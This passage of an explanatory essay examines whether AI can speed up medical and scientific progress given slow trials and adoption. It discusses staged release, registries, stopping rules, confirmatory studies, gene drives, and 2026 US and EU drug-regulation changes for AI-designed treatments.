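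About 1.25 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. A thousand cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need nearly five years. Ten thousand cars would need six months, but a cautious regulator may not allow that many until it has the evidence. A major software update could also make some of the earlier miles less relevant. Slow adoption can therefore delay the evidence needed for wider adoption, even when each car gives feedback quickly.

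Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals, roads and other places where failures kill people. It is weaker for software companies, which can try a new AI tool the day it comes out. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start, as new factories did with electricity, and AI could do some of the reorganising that has taken people so long. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that adoption is slow where safety matters but disputes the word "normal". A technology can take decades to spread and still change human life more than any before it.

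Many AI researchers also seem to expect a long gap between capability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. These dates are not very reliable. In the survey a year earlier, they were 13 and 48 years later, respectively, and changes in wording can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2023.

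### Can researchers work around slow experiments?

The most obvious way to deal with slow feedback is to run more experiments at once. Suppose a trial of a treatment to prevent Alzheimer's disease takes four years and has a 10% chance of success. If researchers start five independent trials, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If they start 50, it is 99.5%. If they start 50 every year instead of five, the delay postpones the extra results by four years, but ten times as many still arrive each year after that.

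Now suppose a successful treatment requires five four-year trials in a row, each designed using the results of the one before. That takes 20 years whether researchers run one series or a thousand. Running a thousand would produce far more treatments in year 20, but none before then. If AI could learn enough from each trial to reduce the series from five trials to two, the wait would fall to eight years. For slow experiments that depend on one another, reducing the number of rounds helps much more than adding laboratories.

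In principle, researchers could prepare for every possible trial result instead of waiting for the actual one. If each trial had three possible outcomes, and each outcome called for a different next trial, they could start all 121 trials in the five-step tree at once and finish in four years. With ten possible outcomes, they would need 11,111 trials. This can work for cheap tests on materials or cells. In people, it would mean giving thousands of patients treatments that the earlier trials would have ruled out. It also requires researchers to know the possible outcomes in advance, so it would not prepare them for a harm that nobody expected.

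Designers can also choose products that need less testing. Makers of seasonal flu vaccines change the strains regularly without running a new large trial each time, because the rest of the vaccine stays much the same. A company could choose a pill that leaves the body within a day over a gene therapy that permanently alters stem cells. Stopping the pill would end the exposure, though it might not undo damage already done. But this approach favours small changes to familiar products, and much of the hope for AI rests on designs that nobody has tried.

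Whether more people should work in the fast fields or the slow ones depends on σ. If fast fields can replace slow ones, people should move into the fast fields. Airliners, for example, are no faster than they were in the 1970s, but video calls have replaced some business flights. If the fields are complements, more people should work in the slow ones. In the first example, with σ at 0.3, a thousandfold improvement in one task raised output by 35%. If nearly everyone doing that task then switched to the slow one, output would be about 2.7 times its original level.

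But companies may not move people in that direction, because investors already prefer to fund treatments for cancers where results come quickly. Governments and charities could offset that preference by paying for long trials and for the data needed to validate early markers.

Changing institutions can remove a lot of waiting, as the COVID-19 vaccines showed. Some of these changes also make the other approaches more effective. Faster approval of hospital contracts lets more trials run at once, and shared trial data helps researchers learn more from each round. But once the paperwork is gone, further reform can shorten a trial only by reducing observation.

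### What evidence would favour each side?

Economic growth is the broadest test. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, well above the roughly 2% usual in the United States. If growth is still near 2% in 2030, that simulation will look much too fast. Growth above 6% by then would be very hard to reconcile with their slower simulation. Either result would be only weak evidence about Amodei's forecast, because his five to ten years begin only once AI is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work independently for weeks.

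Amodei's claim about discoveries is easier to check early. If AI makes major discoveries in biology ten times as frequent, there should be about ten a year on the scale of CRISPR, and biologists could recognise many of them before any drug trial had finished. They would have to agree on what counts as major, preferably in advance. In 2026 Amodei himself said that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", according to Transformer.

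The share of income that goes to computing is an ambiguous test of whether σ is above 1. The share could rise as AI gets cheaper because σ is above 1, but in the model of Aghion and colleagues it can also rise with σ below 1, because machines are taking over more tasks. To tell these apart, economists would have to track spending on a fixed set of tasks as AI makes them cheaper.

The most informative measure for judging Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be the time between an AI system's success in tests and its routine use in hospitals or other settings where mistakes are dangerous. They are probably right about those settings if that gap stays long while AI improves, and probably wrong if it shrinks to a year or two without more accidents. A weak new model is not good evidence for their view, as they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025, after disappointment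 with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them new supporters.

The drug industry's figures for 2025 are weak evidence for the sceptics, even though development took longer than the year before. A drug that finished ten years of trials in 2025 entered them in about 2015, long before today's AI existed. At the same pace, a drug that enters trials in 2026 will finish in 2036. The idle time between trials also grew in 2025, but it can fall much sooner because companies could shorten it for drugs already in development.

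## How should AI-designed interventions be released when their slow harms cannot yet be known?

If AI gets more drugs through development, patients will start taking them sooner, but a harm that takes four years to come to light will still take four years. More harmful products will then be in use at any one time. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives a rough idea of how many. If 20 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for half an hour, there will be about 10 customers inside at any moment. For drugs, the same rule is

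products in use with an undiscovered harm = approvals per year × share later found harmful × average years to discovery

Downing's study covered about 22 approvals a year, and 32% of those drugs later drew a safety action, after a median of 4.2 years. Multiplying these figures gives about 30 approved drugs at any time that have yet to draw the safety action they eventually will. Ten times as many approvals with the same delay would give about 300. The longer record from Doernberg and colleagues gives a similar starting figure of 28, based on 29 approvals a year, a share of 23.2% and a delay of 4.2 years.

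The estimate is rough. It uses the median delay, although Little's law requires the average, and it assumes that the rates stay steady for years. The true number would be higher if some harms were discovered very late or never, and lower if doctors often knew about a harm before the regulator acted. Most of the 30 drugs are less dangerous than the word "harmful" suggests. Few of the safety actions were withdrawals, and doctors can manage many of the other harms with a blood test or by not giving the drug to certain patients.

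Ten times as many products wouldn't necessarily injure ten times as many people, either, because someone with psoriasis will probably take one pill at a time, whether there are three to choose from or thirty. But if the same patients are spread over ten times as many drugs, each drug builds up person-time a tenth as fast, so its rarer harms will take longer to find and the 4.2-year delay could grow.

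A sudden rise in approvals would also look safer at first than it was. Two years after a tenfold jump, companies would have launched about 440 new drugs, and at the old rate regulators would eventually take safety action on about 140 of them. Three-quarters of first safety actions in Downing's data came more than two and a half years after approval. Regulators would therefore have acted on fewer than 35 of the 140 by then, and probably far fewer, because many of the drugs would have been on sale for only a few months.

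To keep the number at 30 with ten times as many approvals, the share of harmful drugs and the delay would each have to fall by about two-thirds. Better design could reduce the share, and better surveillance could reduce the delay for harms that appear quickly.

### Errors that many products share

Little's law gives an average, but the worst case depends on whether products fail independently. Suppose one AI model designs 100 drugs, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious slow harm. If the failures are independent, about two drugs will be harmful, and the chance of more than ten is below 1 in 100,000. If the safety of all 100 instead depends on one assumption that has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is a 98% chance that none is harmful and a 2% chance that all are. The average is still two, but a health system could find that every drug it uses for some disease has the same defect.

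Human designers make shared mistakes too. All six ACE inhibitors that received a boxed warning in the early 1990s were dangerous in pregnancy, and the early gene therapies caused leukaemia in several trials because they used similar vectors. AI could make shared mistakes more common if many companies use a few models trained on the same public data. Those data contain little about harms that take ten years to appear. Checking a design with a second model would help only if that model had learned from different evidence.

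Nobody can yet measure how strongly the failures of AI-designed drugs are correlated, because the FDA had fully approved none by mid-November 2026. One advantage of shared causes is that a harm found in one product is a warning about all the others. Regulators could use that warning only if they knew which products came from the same model, so companies would need to record the model and version used for each design. Hospitals could also avoid relying on a single family of designs for any serious disease.

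### Staged release

Regulators can limit the damage from an unknown harm by letting only some people have a product at first. The gap between stages has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy volunteers an experimental antibody called TGN1412, starting each infusion about ten minutes after the one before. Severe reactions began within about 90 minutes, and by then all six had received the drug. All six suffered organ failure but survived. If the doctors had waited a day after the first infusion, they would have injured one person instead of six. European guidelines have called for such gaps since 2007.

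The same reasoning applies to larger groups and slower harms. Suppose a company has tested a one-off injection on 3,000 people and seen no serious harm within two years. A million people a year want it. Assume that any harm appears exactly two years after the injection, that doctors recognise it at once, and that nothing else causes it. By the rule of three, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

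The regulator now lets 30,000 more people have the injection, then waits two years. At the highest risk compatible with the trial, about 30 of them would suffer the harm. If no cases appear, 33,000 people have had the injection without the harm, and the upper limit on the risk falls to 1 in 11,000. The next stage can include 330,000 people, and the highest plausible number of cases is again about 30. In general, if each stage is g times as large as all the earlier ones together, the number of people harmed in it should not exceed about 3g. A regulator who would accept no more than 15 cases could set g at 5 instead of 10.

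If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the trial would probably have missed it. The 30,000-person stage would produce about three cases, with a 95% chance of at least one. Without a cap, two million people would have had the injection before the first case appeared, and about 200 of them would already have been harmed or would soon fall ill.

If the injection is safe, this protection will have made most of the people who want it wait up to four years without any benefit. The method also fails when the harm takes much longer to appear than each stage lasts. In the earlier toy model with a median latency of ten years, a stage of 30,000 people would almost certainly produce no cases within two years, although 30 of those people would eventually fall ill. The cap would still limit how many people were exposed in those two years, but the absence of cases would not be a reason to raise it.

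### Who should get it first?

If a product has to be scarce at first, the order in which people get it can provide evidence. Doctors would usually treat the sickest patients first, but drawing lots makes later comparisons more reliable, because the sickest patients differ from everyone else.

The Gambia introduced a hepatitis B vaccine for babies in this way between 1986 and 1990. The vaccine was meant to prevent liver cancer, which usually takes decades to develop. The programme could not start everywhere at once, so researchers randomised the order in which 17 vaccination teams began. By the end, roughly 60,000 children had been vaccinated and a similar number of slightly older children had not. Because only newborns received the vaccine, researchers could keep comparing the two groups for decades. A pill that everyone can eventually take would allow a much shorter comparison, because the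 comparison weakens as soon as the last group starts taking it.

After general release, a registry can record everyone who receives a product and what happens to them. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. When it went on sale in the United States in 1990, patients could get it only if they joined a registry and had regular blood tests. Honigfeld and colleagues (1998) reported that 382 of the first 99,502 patients developed this blood disorder and 12 died of it. Earlier experience had suggested there would be about 995 cases and 149 deaths.

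Registries also help doctors learn who is at risk. The makers of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, withdrew it over a rare brain infection, and it returned to the US market in 2006 with a compulsory registry. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012) analysed follow-up data from several sources on nearly 100,000 patients. The risk of infection ranged from less than 0.1 per 1,000 to about 11 per 1,000, depending on a blood test, earlier treatment and whether the patient had taken the drug for more than two years. Doctors could then keep using the drug in patients at low risk.

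But registries make a drug harder to get. The FDA ended the compulsory clozapine programme in 2025 because it judged that doctors could manage the risk without the programme and that the paperwork was keeping patients from an effective drug. When a regulator sets up a registry for an AI-designed product, it could also set an end date, based on the longest delay between use and harm that it has reason to fear.

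### Deciding in advance when to stop

A registry does little good if nobody acts on its findings. Merck had strong evidence against rofecoxib for years but found another explanation for it. A stopping rule makes it harder to dismiss such evidence because the company and the regulator agree beforehand on the result that will halt a release.

Suppose three cases of some illness would occur by chance among the 30,000 people in a stage, and a dangerous product would cause nine more. If the rule is to pause at eight cases, a safe product has about a 1% chance of being paused and the dangerous one has a 91% chance. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous products but also interrupt more safe ones, so the right threshold depends on what patients lose during a pause.

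Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows what can happen when regulators act outside a set procedure. After several patients died of acute liver failure, the FDA demanded that the manufacturer, Sarepta, stop shipping the therapy, rather than follow the agency's published withdrawal process. Parents protested, and the agency then allowed treatment to resume for patients who can still walk. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes this case in a report for ICER, a US institute that assesses the value of medicines.

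They also point out that patients in a trial usually have an independent safety board that looks at interim results and can recommend stopping, but patients who get the same drug from their own doctors during the trial do not. A stopping rule for general use would give those patients similar protection if someone collected the data quickly enough.

### Do companies finish the studies they promise?

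Accelerated approval is the closest existing model for releasing AI-designed drugs before all the evidence is available, but companies are often late with the confirmatory trials it requires. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials that were behind their original schedule.

The broader figures look similar. According to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements commitments progressing on schedule*, about 70% of the 1,636 open studies that FDA had required were on schedule in fiscal 2024, as were 80% of the 386 that companies had promised voluntarily. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counts a study that hasn't started as on schedule if its planned start date hasn't passed, so the 70% includes some studies that were not yet due to start. Companies also failed to send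 13% of the yearly progress reports that were due.

Studies in children are much slower. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* covers drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Companies completed fewer than a quarter of the required studies by the original deadline, and fewer than 60% within ten years of approval. Approvals for children took six years to appear on labels, while findings that a drug did not work or was not safe for them took eight.

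The FDA has a reasonable defence of its record. According to Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*, only 6% of products given accelerated approval at least ten years earlier were still on sale without confirmation. Some of these were antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which nobody can test in people without an outbreak. Most products are eventually confirmed or taken off sale, but patients could take an ineffective drug for as long as ten years before that happens.

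One easily fixed cause of the lateness is that patients have less reason to join a trial, where they might get a placebo, once they can get the drug from a doctor. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials of cancer drugs finished sooner if companies had started them before accelerated approval. A 2022 law allows the FDA to require this early start. It also requires companies to report progress every six months instead of every year and gives the FDA a faster way to withdraw approval.

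The faster procedure seems to help. When companies contested a withdrawal under the old rules, the process took 11 months for one use of the cancer drug Avastin and 30 months for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Under the new rules, it took seven months for the cancer drug Pepaxto. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the average time from accelerated to full approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. If those periods refer to the date of accelerated approval, the figures overstate the drop, because a drug given accelerated approval in 2022 could not yet have taken four years to reach full approval.

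Regulators can also give companies too long to finish confirmatory trials. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examined cancer drugs approved on the basis of trials without a comparison group. FDA allowed more than five years for 34.2% of the confirmatory trials, while the Chinese regulator did so for 2.9%, although most Chinese reviews set no definite deadline. China has proposed a general limit of four years. A single limit for every drug would be too rigid, because a trial that counts deaths from a slow cancer may need longer. But if AI leads to many more early approvals, each late study will matter more, because regulators will have more unconfirmed drugs to track.

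### When waiting costs more lives

Every tool discussed so far makes some patients wait, and some of them will die while waiting. Suppose a cancer kills half of its patients within two years and a new drug reduces this to 30%. If 10,000 people a year develop the disease, each year of delay leads to 2,000 more deaths.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the drug causes a fatal second cancer ten years later in a tenth of surviving patients. Of each year's 10,000 patients, 7,000 would live long enough to face that risk, including those who would have survived without the drug. The expected number of late deaths is 7,000 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 140, compared with 2,000 lives saved. Even if the drug were certain to cause cancer at that rate, there would be only 700 late deaths. Waiting ten years to find out would mean 20,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented, and the answer wouldn't change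 the decision to use it.

In general, waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if some plausible result would change the decision. For a drug like this one, doctors should start treating patients at once while looking for the late cancer.

The calculation assumes that the drug works, but early evidence of that can be wrong. If only one in three such drugs saved lives, the expected number saved would fall to about 670 a year, still far more than 140. Early side effects would reduce the advantage further, but a trial can measure those before approval.

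Releasing drugs early has already produced large benefits. Congress and the FDA loosened the rules during the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying before trials could finish. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. That averages three and a half months each, though a few excellent drugs probably account for much of the gain. Merck says accelerated approval made its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner.

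Regulators have little incentive to take such benefits into account. If a drug injures people, journalists can find them and Congress can ask who approved it, but usually nobody can name the people who died because an approval came a year late. AI could make this bias more harmful, because if AI-designed drugs work more often than today's, each year of delay will keep more good treatments from patients.

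### Healthy people and permanent treatments

The balance changes for people who are not ill. Suppose a daily pill prevents one death per 1,000 healthy users over ten years. A late harm that killed 1 user in 1,000 would cancel that benefit, whereas the cancer drug would still save lives on balance if the late cancer killed a quarter of the survivors. Evidence about slow harms could easily reverse the decision to release the pill, so it is worth waiting for.

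The number of users also matters. If 50 million people took the pill, it would prevent 50,000 deaths in ten years, but it would cause 500,000 deaths if it later turned out to kill 1% of users. A company could first offer the pill to people at high risk of the disease, who have more to gain, and extend it to others as follow-up data accumulate over the years. AI-designed drugs against ageing would be the hardest case, because almost every adult is a possible customer and the most important results take decades to appear.

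Learning from a small first group is more valuable when a treatment is permanent, because patients can stop taking a pill if it proves harmful but can't undo a permanent change to their DNA. Boys with cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy and no matched donor can't wait, so Skysona can be the right choice for them despite its cancer risk. The decision is harder for Otarmeni, a gene therapy that the FDA approved in 2026 for an inherited form of deafness. Deafness isn't fatal, but children learn to speak in their first years, so a child who waits ten years for safety data may lose much of the benefit.

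Long follow-up is the main safeguard for permanent treatments, but a start-up that sells a gene therapy may not survive for 15 years to carry it out. Regulators could require the company to pay the cost of follow-up into a separate fund at approval, and to store blood samples where other researchers can use them. Some patients will still drop out because they move or lose interest, and they may not be typical.

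### Organisms that spread by themselves

None of these safeguards works well for a gene drive. A gene normally passes to half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all offspring inherit it. If copying succeeds 90% of the time and carriers suffer no disadvantage, a drive that starts in 1 of every 1,000 gene copies in a well-mixed population will be in more than half of the copies after 11 generations. Malaria mosquitoes can go through 11 generations in about a year. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used a gene drive to wipe out caged populations of these mosquitoes in 7 to 11 generations.

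Once an organism with a self-spreading gene drive is released, nobody can cap its numbers or carry out a stopping rule. It may spread into areas researchers set aside for comparison and into countries that never agreed to the release. Scientists have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite the first, but the second drive would have its own unknown effects and might not restore the original population.

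There is still a serious case for releasing a gene drive in mosquitoes. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If a gene drive halved that number, each year of delay would mean about 300,000 more deaths. Those deaths have to be weighed against possible harm to an ecosystem.

It therefore makes sense to wait for specific tests, but not indefinitely. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes recommends moving from laboratory cages to confined or isolated field sites and then to larger open releases. Researchers can begin with sterile males, whose modification disappears when they die, and continue with designs that fade out after some generations. Other designs spread only if they start above a certain share of the population, so a few stray mosquitoes would not establish them in the next country. Researchers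 can use these mosquitoes to learn about some ecological effects while the experiment can still be stopped, but not all of them, because removing a species from a whole continent may have effects that removing it from one village does not.

### What regulators changed in 2026

American policy in 2026 moved mainly towards earlier approval. In February, the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre that regulates vaccines and gene therapies, wrote in a medical journal that the default requirement for approval would drop from two trials to one good trial plus supporting evidence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), a law firm note, points out that the change would also apply to treatments for common diseases.

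FDA's one-trial policy may be a smaller change than it sounds. BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had only one main trial. Some experts told BioSpace that FDA would probably still want two trials for more common diseases (*FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*).

A second trial mainly protects against drugs that don't work. At the usual standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing effective in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials. If AI led companies to bring 1,000 useless drugs to that stage, about 25 would pass a single trial, but probably no more than one would pass two. Checking for supporting biological evidence would rule out some of the 25, unless that evidence came from the same mistaken model that had produced the drug. A second trial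 helps less with slow harms. It doubles the number of people observed, but if both trials run at the same time for three years, neither can detect a harm that first appears in the tenth year.

Makary and Prasad put the cost of a single main trial at $30 million to $150 million, according to RAPS's *Experts react to FDA's shift*. *From Signal to Certainty*, which argues for two trials of drugs for chronic lung disease, gives a median of $19 million. It accepts that one trial can sometimes be enough, provided that strong studies follow approval, companies finish them on time and regulators enforce the deadlines. Given the record of late studies, that is a demanding condition. Makary and Prasad did link the policy to a plan to collect more data after approval.

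FDA also tried to shorten its reviews. Under a voucher programme that began in 2025, it aimed to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that 22 drugs received vouchers and 12 of them won approval, several at least eight months sooner than usual. They included Otarmeni and a higher dose of semaglutide. Critics suspected that the government was favouring companies that had agreed to lower their prices. In November, Reuters reported that FDA had shelved the programme, but the health department denied this.

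A faster review means that more people will be taking a drug by the time a slow harm appears. It doesn't shorten the time trial patients are observed before the company applies. Approving a drug for a deadly disease eight months sooner could save many lives, but the gain is smaller and far more people are exposed when the application is for a higher dose of a drug that millions already use.

Treatments made for only one or a few patients cannot be tested in a trial of useful size. Draft guidance from February would let FDA approve some of these treatments based on a "plausible mechanism", meaning a good biological reason to expect that correcting a particular defect will help. In October, FDA also announced a plan for more flexible reviews of rare-disease drugs generally (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). AI could help design many such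 treatments. Researchers would then have to look for late harms by pooling data from patients whose treatments differ in one component but share the rest, such as the vector.

It is unclear how much of this will last. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told a member of Congress that journal articles by Makary and Prasad on cell therapies and the plausible-mechanism pathway were not FDA policy, according to *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The one-trial default had also appeared in a journal article. Diamantas is now leaving too, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect no permanent head before the end of President Trump's term. Frequent changes of leadership are a particular problem when harms are slow, because a company that accepts 15 years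 of follow-up in exchange for early approval will deal with several commissioners before the follow-up ends.

The European Union chose a slower and more formal route. Its new pharmaceutical law enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of it will apply only from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines. The law cuts the time for scientific assessment from 210 days to 180, or 150 for accelerated reviews. It also lets EMA assess data in phases for medicines of major public interest, and lets regulators set up "sandboxes" to test new rules for products that don't fit the existing ones. Industry representatives called the package an "opportunity missed", according to Barrie's *EU’s new pharma package an “opportunity missed” industry says* (2026).

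European authorisations have normally come up for renewal after five years, but under the new law they will last indefinitely unless EMA's scientific committees ask for a renewal on safety grounds. This saves paperwork for the many medicines with no new problems, and the agency will still monitor them. But for a permanent treatment whose harms might take ten years to appear, the committees could ask at approval for a renewal date set for when the first patients have been followed that long.
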